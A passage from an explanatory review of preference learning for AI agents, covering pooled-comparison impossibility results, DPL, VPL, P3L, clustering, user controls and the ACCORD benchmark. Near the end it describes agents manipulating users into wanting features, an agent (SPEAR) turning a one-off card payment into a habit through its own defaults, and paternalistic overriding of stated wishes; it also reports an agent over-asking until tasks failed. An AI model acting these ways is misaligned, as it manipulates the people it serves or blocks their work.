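Each group ranks the manners in the same order as before, so the answers would be the same. But A is now best on average. An algorithm that picks M would be right for the original customers and badly wrong for these. It couldn't tell which customers it has, however many answers it collected, because a user who slightly prefers A to M clicks the same button as a user who can't stand M. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar pair of populations to prove that an algorithm can't always recover the ranking by average value from noise-free comparisons.

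Real people are less consistent, which can help. Suppose the original customers answer with a rationality factor of 5. The 60% only slightly prefer A to M, so they pick A 62% of the time. The 40% strongly prefer M and pick it 99% of the time. The summed win rates become 1.15 for M, 1.03 for B and 0.82 for A, which is the same order as the averages.

However, this doesn't work for every population. Shirali and colleagues proved that the ranking by average reward can't be learned without information about who gave which answer (Proposition 5.1). The result holds for two or more options, two or more types of user, and any continuous model of choice (one where a small change in value never makes the choice probability jump), such as the Bradley–Terry model.

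A small example shows why. Under this model, someone who picks A over B with probability p values A more than B by ln(p / (1 − p)). If all customers pick A 45% of the time, the average difference is −0.20, so B is better. Now suppose 90% of customers pick A 39% of the time and the other 10% pick it 99% of the time. Customers overall still pick A 45% of the time, but the average difference is 0.9 × (−0.45) + 0.1 × 4.60 = +0.06, so A is better. The few customers with strong preferences change the average difference much more than they change how often A is picked overall.

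Shirali and colleagues' most general proof uses an extreme version of this effect. They start with any group of users, multiply all their values by, say, 100, and add indifferent users until the original ones make up 1% of the total. The average differences between options stay the same, but 99% of the answers are now coin tosses. With larger multipliers, the pooled answers get as close to 50–50 as one likes, whichever option is best on average. So for any fixed number of answers, there is a population in which an algorithm can do little better than guess.

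#### How much can users lose?

The proof relies on users with enormous values. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead keep all values between 0 and 1 and ask how bad the outcome can get. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best possible average value divided by the average the method achieves. In the noise-free coffee example, it is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

They found that if each user answers one question, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2 when the rationality factor β is large. Borda's worst case is between about β and the order of β². These bounds grow with β because a higher β means users answer more carefully, and careful answers reveal less about how strongly people feel.

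A voting rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the β/2 limit. It picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat its pick on average in majority comparisons. But if one option beats every other by majority, the rule always picks it, so with noise-free answers it would also choose A. The failure in the coffee example therefore comes from the answers, which lack the information needed to choose M, rather than from Borda in particular.

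### Disagreement or noise?

If A beats M in 60% of answers, it could be that 60% of users always prefer A, or that every user slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. One answer per user can't distinguish these cases, but asking each user twice can. Users with fixed opinions would always repeat their answer, while users who pick A 60% of the time would repeat theirs in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, if they didn't remember the first one.

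The distinction matters because pooling works well for some kinds of noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Random slips might meet this condition, but the original coffee customers' deviations don't. Their values for A are either 0.4 above its average or 0.6 below, while their values for M don't vary.

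Many models nevertheless treat conflicting answers as errors. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that assume everyone shares the same scores and differs only in reliability:

P(user u picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γᵤ × (score of i − score of j)))

Here γᵤ is user u's consistency, and inconsistent users get less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews one model that is effectively a mixture of a reward and its exact opposite. Such a model is useful for catching paid workers who click carelessly or maliciously. But in the coffee example, the 40% rank the three manners in the reverse order of the 60%, so the model could explain their answers perfectly by treating them as people who answer backwards.

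The noise in one person's choices doesn't always cancel out either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the Bradley–Terry fit can be wrong even with unlimited data.

### Recording who answered

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many times each person must repeat a comparison for the company to recover the ranking by average value. The number grows with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average value between two options, and the paper proves that this many repeats is both sufficient and necessary. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats per person, though the company also needs many more users.

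This result depends on users answering somewhat inconsistently, and Aiyer and Shao assume that β is known and fixed and that repeated answers are independent. If users always picked the manner they valued more, repeating the question would not show how strongly they preferred it. Repeated answers may also be hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao note that one large chatbot-comparison site had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person on average.

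According to Shirali and colleagues, if the data only link pairs of answers from the same person, a developer can estimate how much users differ and partly correct the fit. If every type of user answers every question, the developer can learn the true average, but only from the questions on which all types agree.

Agreement is informative because the chance that everyone picks M is the product of their individual chances, and under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying these chances adds up the users' scores. Suppose we pair one customer from each coffee group, with β = 5. The first values A 0.1 more than M, and the second values M 0.9 more than A, so M's total score is 0.8 higher. When the two make the same choice, the probability that they choose M is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.8)) ≈ 98%.

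In a test with three simulated user types who preferred chatbot conversations of different lengths, learning from agreement raised the reward's match with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the method discards every disagreement, and the researchers proved that with more than three types, any method that trains a policy directly on such answers must do the same to reach the true average. With the noise-free coffee customers, the two groups disagree about every pair, so no data would be left. The researchers suggest learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them instead.

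Other information can help reveal how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues' survey covers response times, questions about the best of three options, and models in which two comparisons per person identify the mix of user types. *ResponseRank* (2025) also learns preference strength from more than choices alone. However, averaging learned scores is fair only if people's scales are comparable. Careful customers may get more influence than they should, because their consistent answers look like strong preferences.

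### When is Borda count good enough?

Borda count avoids the problem of comparing users' scales, because each comparison counts the same however strongly the user feels. As a result, it gives less weight to extreme values, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be good or bad. It can be good because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but it is harmful when a minority has much more at stake. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

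According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, and critics complain that this makes it favour bland ones. This is only a tendency. In the coffee example, with three manners and noise-free answers, Borda picked the divisive A over the compromise M. It picked M when N was added, or when users answered less consistently. Borda seems a reasonable rule when users' preferences are about equally strong and the options are a fair sample of what the robot can do. For example, it would probably work for small differences in speed, but not for a manner that frightens some users.

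Borda also gives people a reason to lie. If the 40% falsely said that they preferred M to B, M's total would rise to 1.4, ahead of A's 1.2. The robot would then use M, which is worth 0.9 to them, instead of A, which is worth nothing to them.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), replaces each option's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, a neural network gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and training makes the observed choices likely under this formula:

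P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large spread σ moves the prediction towards 50%, so an option that wins about half the time against both good and bad rivals gets a large σ. The other version gives each option a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

The r² measure is the share of variation in scores that comes from the options themselves rather than from hidden context. The researchers tested it on comparisons of chatbot responses made under one of two instructions, either to prefer the more helpful response or to prefer the less harmful one. The models were not given the instruction. With the first version of DPL, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, so DPL detected the conflict.

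DPL can also support cautious choices if options are ranked by the low end of their distributions. The researchers tested this on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version of DPL preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when ranking by average score, but in only 13.4% when ranking by the low end. With low-end ranking, it was slightly less accurate about helpfulness than the ordinary model (66.2% against 68.2%).

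The hidden context in this test was artificially strong. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons according to the opposite instruction. The conflict was also between two instructions rather than between individual users.

DPL can't avoid the impossibility result either. The noise-free coffee answers fit the original customers, who disagree most about A, and the second set of customers, who disagree least about A, equally well. DPL could show that users disagree, but not which manner some of them find worthless. Even if it correctly identified A as divisive, the robot could only use the safe option, M, for everyone. To use A for the 60% and B for the 40%, which would be worth 1.0 to every user, the robot would need a model that infers each user's wishes.

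## Can one agent serve users who want different things?

The company that sells coffee robots could train a separate policy for each customer, but most of what the robot has to learn, such as how to hold a cup, is the same for everyone. It takes less training to learn the common part once and keep only a small part for each user.

The small part can be a *latent user variable*, a short list of numbers that summarises what a user wants. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) learn such a list for each known user of a language model. New users get a generic list, so the method benefits only people whose feedback was in the training data.

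### Inferring the user from a few answers

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer the list from a new user's answers. Their method, VPL, has three parts shared by all users. An *encoder* takes several comparisons by one person and produces a bell-shaped distribution over the latent variable z. A reward model scores a situation for a given z, and a policy chooses actions based on the situation and z.

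The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward model's scores into P(answer | z), the probability of an answer given z.

During training, the program gives the encoder some of a person's answers and has the reward model predict an answer by the same person. It maximises:

average of log P(answer | z) − KL(q(z | the person's answers) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p is a standard distribution that is the same for everybody. The average is over people, answers and values of z drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises treating a person as different from anyone else, so training favours this only when it improves the predictions.

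The data must show which answers came from the same person, but they don't need to include names. Poddar and colleagues point out that answers are easy to group by person when people answer questions in batches.

The policy trains on randomly drawn values of z. After a new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers their z, and the policy can use it without further training.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so rewards can be far larger for some values of z than for others, which disrupts the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the probability that the user would prefer the situation to a randomly chosen one, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is effectively a Borda count of one user's choices, so it keeps that user's ranking of single situations. It could still change their ranking of whole trajectories, because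 it compresses extreme scores before the program adds them up.

#### Tests of VPL

The control experiments used simulated users and four kinds of task:

- reaching a user's preferred place in a maze, out of two or ten
- putting a box in one of two places on a table
- taking a bowl to one of five places in a home
- tidying kitchen objects by material or by function

VPL's policies succeeded more often than policies trained on a single reward or on distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each option a range of scores. In the maze, the agent trained on a single reward went to the wrong place, while VPL did about as well as an agent told each user's goal. Poddar and colleagues also tried the bowl task with 100 simulated users, and VPL still did much better than the other methods. When the program chose its questions by information gain about z, it needed half as many to perform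 equally well.

They then tested whether VPL could predict users' choices between pieces of text. In the pet dataset, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about cats and dogs. In the other dataset, each user judged chatbot responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the share of choices that models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly.

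| | Single reward | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Chatbot responses, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot responses, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama 2 model and two users, VPL scored 76.4% and the single reward 47.2%.

The single reward could not have done well with two users, because the researchers had removed every pair of responses on which the users agreed, so whichever response it preferred was right for one and wrong for the other. VPL's smaller lead with four users is more informative. Two or three of them gave the same answer on some pairs, so a few answers might not show which user was answering.

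VPL did about as well as an ordinary single reward when all the training data came from one user (77.2% against 77.0%). It also outperformed the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of a new user's answers. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the single reward.

### Personalising from anonymous answers

A company may have kept its customers' answers without recording which ones came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, called P3L.

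A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to two copies of the same trajectory with different parts hidden, and different lists to different trajectories. For each comparison, the program subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It then applies *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. It also keeps the opposite of each direction, since some users may want less of what others want more of.

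Suppose the lists contain only speed and laptop clearance, and customers have compared only routes A and B. The difference is (0.6, −0.7) for everyone who picked A and (−0.6, 0.7) for everyone who picked B. All the variation lies along one line, which runs from "faster and closer to the laptop" to "slower and further away".

A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets:

weight of direction i ∝ exp(average of log P(answer | direction i))

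P is the Bradley–Terry probability with direction i as the feature weights. If the new user picks A, "faster" gets a weight of 0.72 and "slower" gets 0.28. The weighted sum of these two directions gives a reward that favours speed, and the program trains a new policy to maximise it.

The formula averages the answers instead of adding them up, so a hundred more choices of A over B would leave these weights unchanged. P3L can learn what a user wants this way, but it doesn't become more certain as consistent answers accumulate.

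P3L uses the pooled answers only to learn how people differ, and learns what a new user wants from that user's own answers. So it doesn't contradict the proof that pooled answers can't reveal which option is best on average.

#### Comparison with VPL

Kalra and colleagues compared VPL with the anonymous version of P3L and with a version whose training data identifies who gave each answer. Their tests covered driving, reaching for one of four goals, moving a simulated human body, and doing two, three or four kitchen chores with a robot arm. Each simulated user cared about only one objective, such as speed, or one chore, such as opening the microwave.

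The "answers" columns show how often each method predicted answers it hadn't seen. The "policy" columns show the average reward by the users' own standards or, for chores, the success rate. Where the researchers trained VPL's policy in two ways, the table gives the better result.

| | VPL: answers | P3L with identities: answers | Anonymous P3L: answers | VPL: policy | P3L with identities: policy | Anonymous P3L: policy |
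|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 8.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Reaching | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Human body | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% | −46.2 | −10.5 | −38.8 |
| Two chores | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% | 36.3% | 83.4% | 33.4% |
| Three chores | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 13.4% | 79.9% | 24.3% |
| Four chores | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 10.3% | 66.1% | 4.6% |

With user identities, P3L had the best policy in every test except driving, where VPL led. VPL's lead seems to come from its training algorithm, because its score fell to 4.4 when the researchers trained it with the algorithm they used for P3L.

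With three chores, Anonymous P3L predicted 82.7% of users' answers, but its policies mostly satisfied only one of the three users. The robot opened the microwave in 70.2% of attempts for the user who wanted that, but it moved the kettle in only 2.8% of attempts for the second user and never flipped the light switch for the third. Accurate predictions of a user's choices are therefore poor evidence that the agent will do what that user wants.

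VPL surprisingly predicted answers less accurately than a single pooled reward in five of the six tests, although beating such a reward was its main achievement in Poddar and colleagues' experiments. Kalra and colleagues attribute some of its problems to *posterior collapse*, in which an encoder stops distinguishing between users. They also report that the encoder produced invalid numbers in some training runs, and they got it to work by giving it fewer answers at a time. In the body-movement test they gave it only one, while P3L used 250. VPL's original experiments compared single situations or pieces of text, whereas some trajectories here were 280 steps long. The comparison therefore shows that VPL is hard to train on long movements, but it isn't strong evidence against latent user variables in general.

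P3L took less than 15 seconds to train in each of the driving, reaching and body-movement tests. VPL took 132 seconds for driving, 225 seconds for reaching and about five hours for body movement. But P3L's times don't include training the policy, which it has to do separately for every new user. That took 200,000 practice steps for driving, 7 million for reaching and 10 million for body movement. VPL was designed to train one policy for everybody, so it could need much less training overall for a company with thousands of customers.

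P3L also accepts any number of answers from a new user. In the reaching test, it correctly predicted about 90% of answers whether it had received few or many. Kalra and colleagues had to retrain VPL for each number of answers, and VPL predicted less accurately even with 100 times as many. The need to retrain comes from the encoder they used, since the language version of VPL accepts between two and eight answers.

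#### Users unlike those in training

The researchers then left one type of user out of the training data and gave each method 30 answers from that type.

| | VPL | P3L with identities | Anonymous P3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: answers predicted | 42.7% | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| Driving: policy | −5.3 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Reaching: answers predicted | 42.3% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Reaching: policy | 19.6 | 32.6 | 22.7 |

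P3L did much better, but the reaching test may have suited it. Some of the goals are opposites, such as left and right, and P3L keeps the opposite of every direction it finds. What it learns from users who want to go right can therefore partly serve users who want to go left. A user who cares about noise, when no earlier user did, would be a harder test.

### Learning policies for different trade-offs

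If the designers know which objectives users disagree about, they can train policies for many trade-offs in advance and choose one for each user. They only need policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Suppose the robot has four routes:

| | Speed | Laptop clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
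| C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B is faster than C and further from the laptop, so no one who likes speed and clearance has a reason to choose C. The other three are Pareto-optimal, because choosing one of them over another always gives up some speed or some clearance.

But a weighted sum would never choose D. If the two weights add up to 1, A scores higher than D when the weight on speed is above 0.43, and B scores higher than D when it is below 0.67. D is the only acceptable route for a user who insists on at least 0.5 for both features, so an agent that selects policies by feature weights alone can't serve this user.

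Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose starting each new user on a default policy and switching to another based on the user's reactions, such as facial expressions. They mention thresholds as an alternative to weighted sums. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that the agent has to do something unwelcome before it can learn from the reaction.

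#### Finding groups that nobody labelled

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat each comparison as an objective, so they don't need a separate list of objectives. A policy meets an objective if it makes the preferred trajectory more likely than the rejected one. They proved that if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's comparisons.

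To find such policies, they start with a random collection of candidates and use *lexicase selection*. The program takes the comparisons one at a time in random order and discards every remaining candidate that fails each one. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, it keeps them all and moves on. If the first comparison is one where a customer who wants speed chose A over B, only candidates that favour A survive, so a later answer that favours B has no effect. In another shuffle, the answer for B may come first. The program repeats this many times, makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

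A new user then answers some questions, and the program picks the policy that fits them best. In one simple test, answers numbering 2% of the training data were enough to find a suitable reward function for each group. In another, one group wanted a simulated robot arm to move slowly and safely while the other wanted it to finish quickly. The method generally found better policies for both groups, and better compromises between the groups, than the comparison methods did.

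Mistakes matter more here than in methods that average over many answers. If a customer clicks the wrong button and the shuffle puts that answer first, the program may discard every candidate that suits real people.

#### Grouping users by what they value

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means from how much each person cares about it. They ask a user which of two trajectories better fits a value such as safety, and which one the user prefers. They assume that people roughly agree on the first question but differ on the second.

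The program learns one reward for each value and a set of weights for each cluster of users. The rewards are the same for everyone. The program assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their preferences, then improves the rewards and weights, and repeats these two steps. A single policy takes the weights as input, so it can serve every cluster.

In a driving task with three values (reaching the destination, safety and comfort), the researchers simulated 28 people with 14 different sets of weights. The program put them in four to six clusters, which predicted 90.8% of their preferences on average. In a firefighting task, it put 15 people with five sets of weights in four or five clusters, with 96.8% accuracy.

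Clustering can give people a trade-off they don't want. Suppose a cluster contains two users, whose weights for speed and clearance are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.65, 0.35), so the robot takes route A for both. The second user scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.65, so they lose 0.05. A user closer to the edge of a cluster would lose more.

Each person in the driving task also had to make 400 comparisons before the main training began, and the program could request more later. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their method needs more data from a new user than methods based on latent user variables, but its weights are easy to interpret.

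### Giving users the controls

An agent doesn't have to infer how fast a user wants it to move if it has a speed control. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024), in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, trained a robot arm to paint a shape while the user moved two sliders. One changed the brush's height, and therefore the width of the stroke, and the other changed the brush's angle.

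During training, the program sets the sliders at random. A second neural network estimates their positions from the robot's behaviour, and the robot earns more reward when the estimates are accurate, so it learns to behave in a visibly different way at each setting. The robot gets a penalty if it fails or stops making progress at any slider setting.

Twenty-three people painted a house and a heart in three ways: with the sliders, with one of six fixed styles chosen beforehand, and with a handheld controller and some computer assistance. With the sliders, 82% of participants felt in control, compared with 73% with the controller and 30% with the fixed styles. The sliders were preferred to the fixed styles by 83% of participants.

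The fixed styles, though, took much less mental effort and produced the most consistent tracing. Some participants considered them ideal for mass production. People may also enjoy controlling how a robot paints but be less willing to adjust sliders while waiting for coffee.

Sheidlower and colleagues assume that designers know which aspects of the behaviour users want to change. They also warn that having many controls could make the system hard to use. Sliders would suit speed or force, but not a feature that the designers didn't anticipate.

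### What a new user has to supply

| Design | Shared by all users | Specific to one user | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Encoder, reward model and policy | Latent user variable | Several comparisons, such as two to eight in the language tests |
| P3L | Trajectory encoder and preference directions | Weights on the directions, and a policy | 15 to 250 comparisons in the main tests |
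| Pareto-optimal policies | The collection of policies | The choice of policy | Comparisons, reactions or feature weights |
| Clusters | A reward for each value, and one policy | Membership of a cluster | Enough comparisons to find the right cluster |
| User-set controls | One policy | Slider positions | The slider positions |

Methods that rely on a few answers tend to work worst for unusual users. Suppose 1% of customers are laptop-minded, the rest are speed-minded, and all of them answer with a rationality factor of 5. If a new customer picks route B over A, the probability that they are laptop-minded is still only 5%. It rises to 22% after a second such answer and 61% after a third, assuming the answers are independent. In the earlier example, where the two groups were equally common, one answer raised the probability to 84%.

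P3L can also lose rare preferences before a new user answers anything, because it keeps only the directions with the most variation, and a few unusual users add little variation. In Kalra and colleagues' driving test, one user cared only about avoiding collisions. The policy trained on a single pooled reward scored −6.3 for this user, better than P3L with identities (−11.0) or anonymous P3L (−20.5). The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this kind of driving.

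Some answers also give the agent little information about the user. In Poddar and colleagues' tidying task, both types of user put certain objects in the same place, so questions about those objects couldn't distinguish the two types. The number of questions needed also depends on what the agent needs to know. There are 120 ways to rank five places for a bowl, so learning a user's whole ranking can take seven comparisons even if every answer is correct, while finding only their favourite takes four.

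### When something simpler is enough

Separate policies are reasonable when there are only a few ways to do a task and many people want each one. The company can train and test each policy thoroughly, and the user picks from a short menu, as with the six painting styles. P3L reduces the work of learning the rewards, but it still trains a separate policy for each user.

A plain instruction is better still if the user can say what they want and the agent has learned to follow it. In one test, P3L used 180 comparisons to work out which of four chores a user wanted, but the user could have just named the chore, such as "microwave". VPL's maze results also support this, since an agent that was told the goal did about as well as one that inferred it.

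Inference is more useful when people can recognise what they like but can't describe it precisely. For example, they may not be able to say how hard a robot should press or how much speed they would give up to protect a laptop. The simulated users in these experiments mostly had preferences that fit in a few words, so the experiments don't show how much inference would help when preferences are hard to describe.

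## What if a user's preferences change, conflict or are not yet formed?

In most of these experiments, the simulated users' preferences stay the same throughout the questioning, but real customers' preferences may change. For example, someone who has always wanted coffee fast might buy an expensive laptop and start to prefer the slow route.

A robot that updates by Bayes' rule keeps counting old choices. Say it started with even odds, uses a rationality factor of 5 and has seen the customer pick route A over route B ten times. The customer now picks B every time. The robot still gives a higher probability to the customer being speed-minded after nine of these choices, but not after the tenth.

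The robot will adapt faster if it assumes that people's preferences can change. If it allows a 5% chance that the customer's preference switches before each choice, two picks of B raise the probability that the customer is laptop-minded to 68%. But a speed-minded customer will also pick B twice in a row about 2% of the time through ordinary inconsistency, so a robot that forgets quickly will sometimes change routes for no reason. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can detect changes in its surroundings or its own body by comparing what it senses with what it expected. It has no such signal when a person's preferences change.

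### Preferences that give way or appear during a task

*ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark for shopping and travel agents in which the simulated user's preferences can bend or emerge during the conversation. It covers four kinds of preference, which the paper illustrates with a flight to New York:

- *Hard underspecification*: the user has a firm preference but hasn't mentioned it, such as the travel dates.
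- *Soft underspecification*: the user has an unmentioned preference but would give it up if necessary, such as avoiding layovers.
- *Unachievable preference*: the user wants something that isn't available, such as a fare below any on offer, and has to settle for something else.
- *Triggered preference*: the user forms the preference only on seeing what is available. They may not think about checked luggage until the agent finds a fare that includes it.

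Most of the benchmark's preferences are about what the user gets, but preferences about how a task is done can work the same way. For example, someone may have no view on which way a mug's handle should point until a robot offers to turn it.

To create a shopping task, the researchers pick a product from a simulated shop with more than a million items and turn its properties into the user's preferences. They then alter some of these preferences. In one task, the user wants strawberry protein powder but will settle for vanilla, would be only 4/10 satisfied with a powder that contains genetically modified ingredients, and cares about the pack size only if the agent mentions the right one. In the travel tasks, the agent makes two to four bookings, choosing each from about 14 options, only one of which meets every preference.

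A language model, GPT-5.1, plays the user according to strict rules. It states a firm preference only when the agent asks about it. It says it is flexible, or names a fallback, only after the agent reports a problem. It reveals a triggered preference only if the agent brings up the exact feature it concerns, and it deflects general questions.

The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 for the tasks that agents completed. The ranges cover all five models tested.

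| | Shopping: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shopping: all models | Travel: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Travel: all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.80 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.88 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.93 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61–0.82 | 0.61 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.65 | 0.38–0.66 |

Soft preferences may look the easiest only because an agent gets partial credit for missing them. In the travel tasks, this credit ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If it averages 0.5, Claude's score of 0.93 means it met about 86% of soft preferences, compared with 88% of firm ones.

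The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind on both benchmarks. That is true for shopping, but in the travel tasks three of the five models scored at least as well on triggered preferences as on unachievable ones. The likely reason is that the one fully suitable flight also satisfies the triggered preference, so an agent can choose it for other reasons without ever mentioning the feature. An agent is much less likely to satisfy the preference by chance when choosing among a million products. The shopping scores are also based on only about 35 triggered preferences. Even when an agent mentioned the right feature, GPT-5.1, which simulated the user, failed to reveal the preference in about 22% of cases in shopping and 25% in travel.

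Claude completed 93% of the shopping tasks and all of the travel tasks, but satisfied every preference in only 26% and 21% of them, respectively. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also tried making agents state before every step whether they were unsure about a preference and, if so, ask the user. This hardly helped the stronger models. Llama 3.1 asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

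Asking more questions can't directly reveal a triggered preference, because the user hasn't formed it yet. The agent has to describe what is available. By contrast, an unachievable preference presents an obvious obstacle, which prompted the agents in iPrefBench to ask more questions.

ACCORD still assumes a fixed preference in one respect, because the simulated user's instructions contain the triggered preference from the start. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent mentions the right feature, not how people come to want things. A real runner who hears about shoes with carbon-fibre plates might want them, or might want them only because the agent made them sound important. An agent that earns credit for triggering preferences could learn to talk users into wanting features.

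### What people say, what they do and what they value

Even a settled preference can be hard to identify, because a person's words and actions may suggest different preferences. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask how much risk an agent should take on a user's behalf, and distinguish three kinds of preference it could follow. *Stated preferences* are those the user reports. *Revealed preferences* are those that best explain what the user does. *Deep preferences* are those that would best satisfy the user's underlying values and commitments.

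One of their examples is a travel assistant that asks how early its user gets to the airport. Suppose this user is flying to her sister's wedding and tells the assistant to get her to the airport two hours before departure. Her records show that she usually arrives 50 minutes before, and that she missed two of her last ten flights. Being at the wedding matters most to her on this trip, and no later flight would arrive in time. An agent that follows her stated preference books a car that reaches the airport two hours before departure. One that follows her revealed preference books a car that arrives 50 minutes before. One that follows her deep preference books her a flight for the day before.

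The agent might follow her words because she may want it to do better than she does, which Clatterbuck and colleagues sum up as "do as I say, not as I do". They also cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which people's answers to general questions about their willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of their overall attitude. But people also misjudge themselves, remember unusual events better than ordinary ones, and give answers that make them look good. She may have said two hours because she thinks a responsible traveller should say that.

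Her records don't depend on her memory and are probably the better guide to what she would do if she made the arrangements herself. She may hate waiting at the gate more than she admits. But records don't show why she did something, and she may have been late because of childcare or traffic.

Clatterbuck and colleagues' restaurant example shows how behaviour can mislead an agent about values. Kate can try for a table at an exciting new restaurant, with a 50% chance of getting one, or book a dull one with certainty. Suppose the new restaurant is worth 10 to her, the dull one 4 and a failed attempt 0. Trying for the new one is worth 5 on average, but Kate books the dull one because she dislikes the risk. An agent that assumes she maximises the average would wrongly conclude that the new restaurant is worth less than 8 to her, and would miss her caution.

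Deep preferences seem the best ones to follow, since they are what the user would care about most on reflection, but they are also the hardest to discover. Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside, and suggest that if deep preferences differ from the other two kinds, developers should impose constraints that the agent doesn't learn from the user. The weakness of this approach is that a company then decides for a traveller it has never met, who may have an excellent reason not to fly a day early.

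The methods in earlier sections mostly use the first two kinds. Typed corrections express stated preferences, while demonstrations and browsing histories show revealed ones. Preference queries fall between the two, because the user makes a choice but usually doesn't have to live with the result.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. It may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they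 have made.

In the wedding example, the agent would mention that missing the flight would mean missing the ceremony, suggest travelling a day early, and then book whatever she chose. This seems the best of the options when there is time to ask, because she can reconsider her stated preference before the agent acts on it.

### How a one-off permission becomes a habit

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes how an agent can turn a temporary arrangement into a lasting one. A user's company payment account is unavailable, so the user lets the agent pay for a flight with a personal card just this once, planning to claim the money back. On the next trip, the agent suggests the personal card again, and the user accepts because it is convenient. After a few more trips, the user is routinely lending money to their employer and filling in forms to recover it.

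The paper's other example is a user who says that a flight from a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. An agent that saves this as a rule may keep applying it on trips where a short journey to the airport matters more than the saving.

An agent that learns from revealed preferences is especially prone to this mistake. If the user accepts the personal card five times, the agent counts five pieces of evidence that the user likes paying that way. But the agent suggested the card each time, so it is partly measuring the effect of its own default, and it can infer a strong preference for the card in someone who would never have chosen it unprompted.

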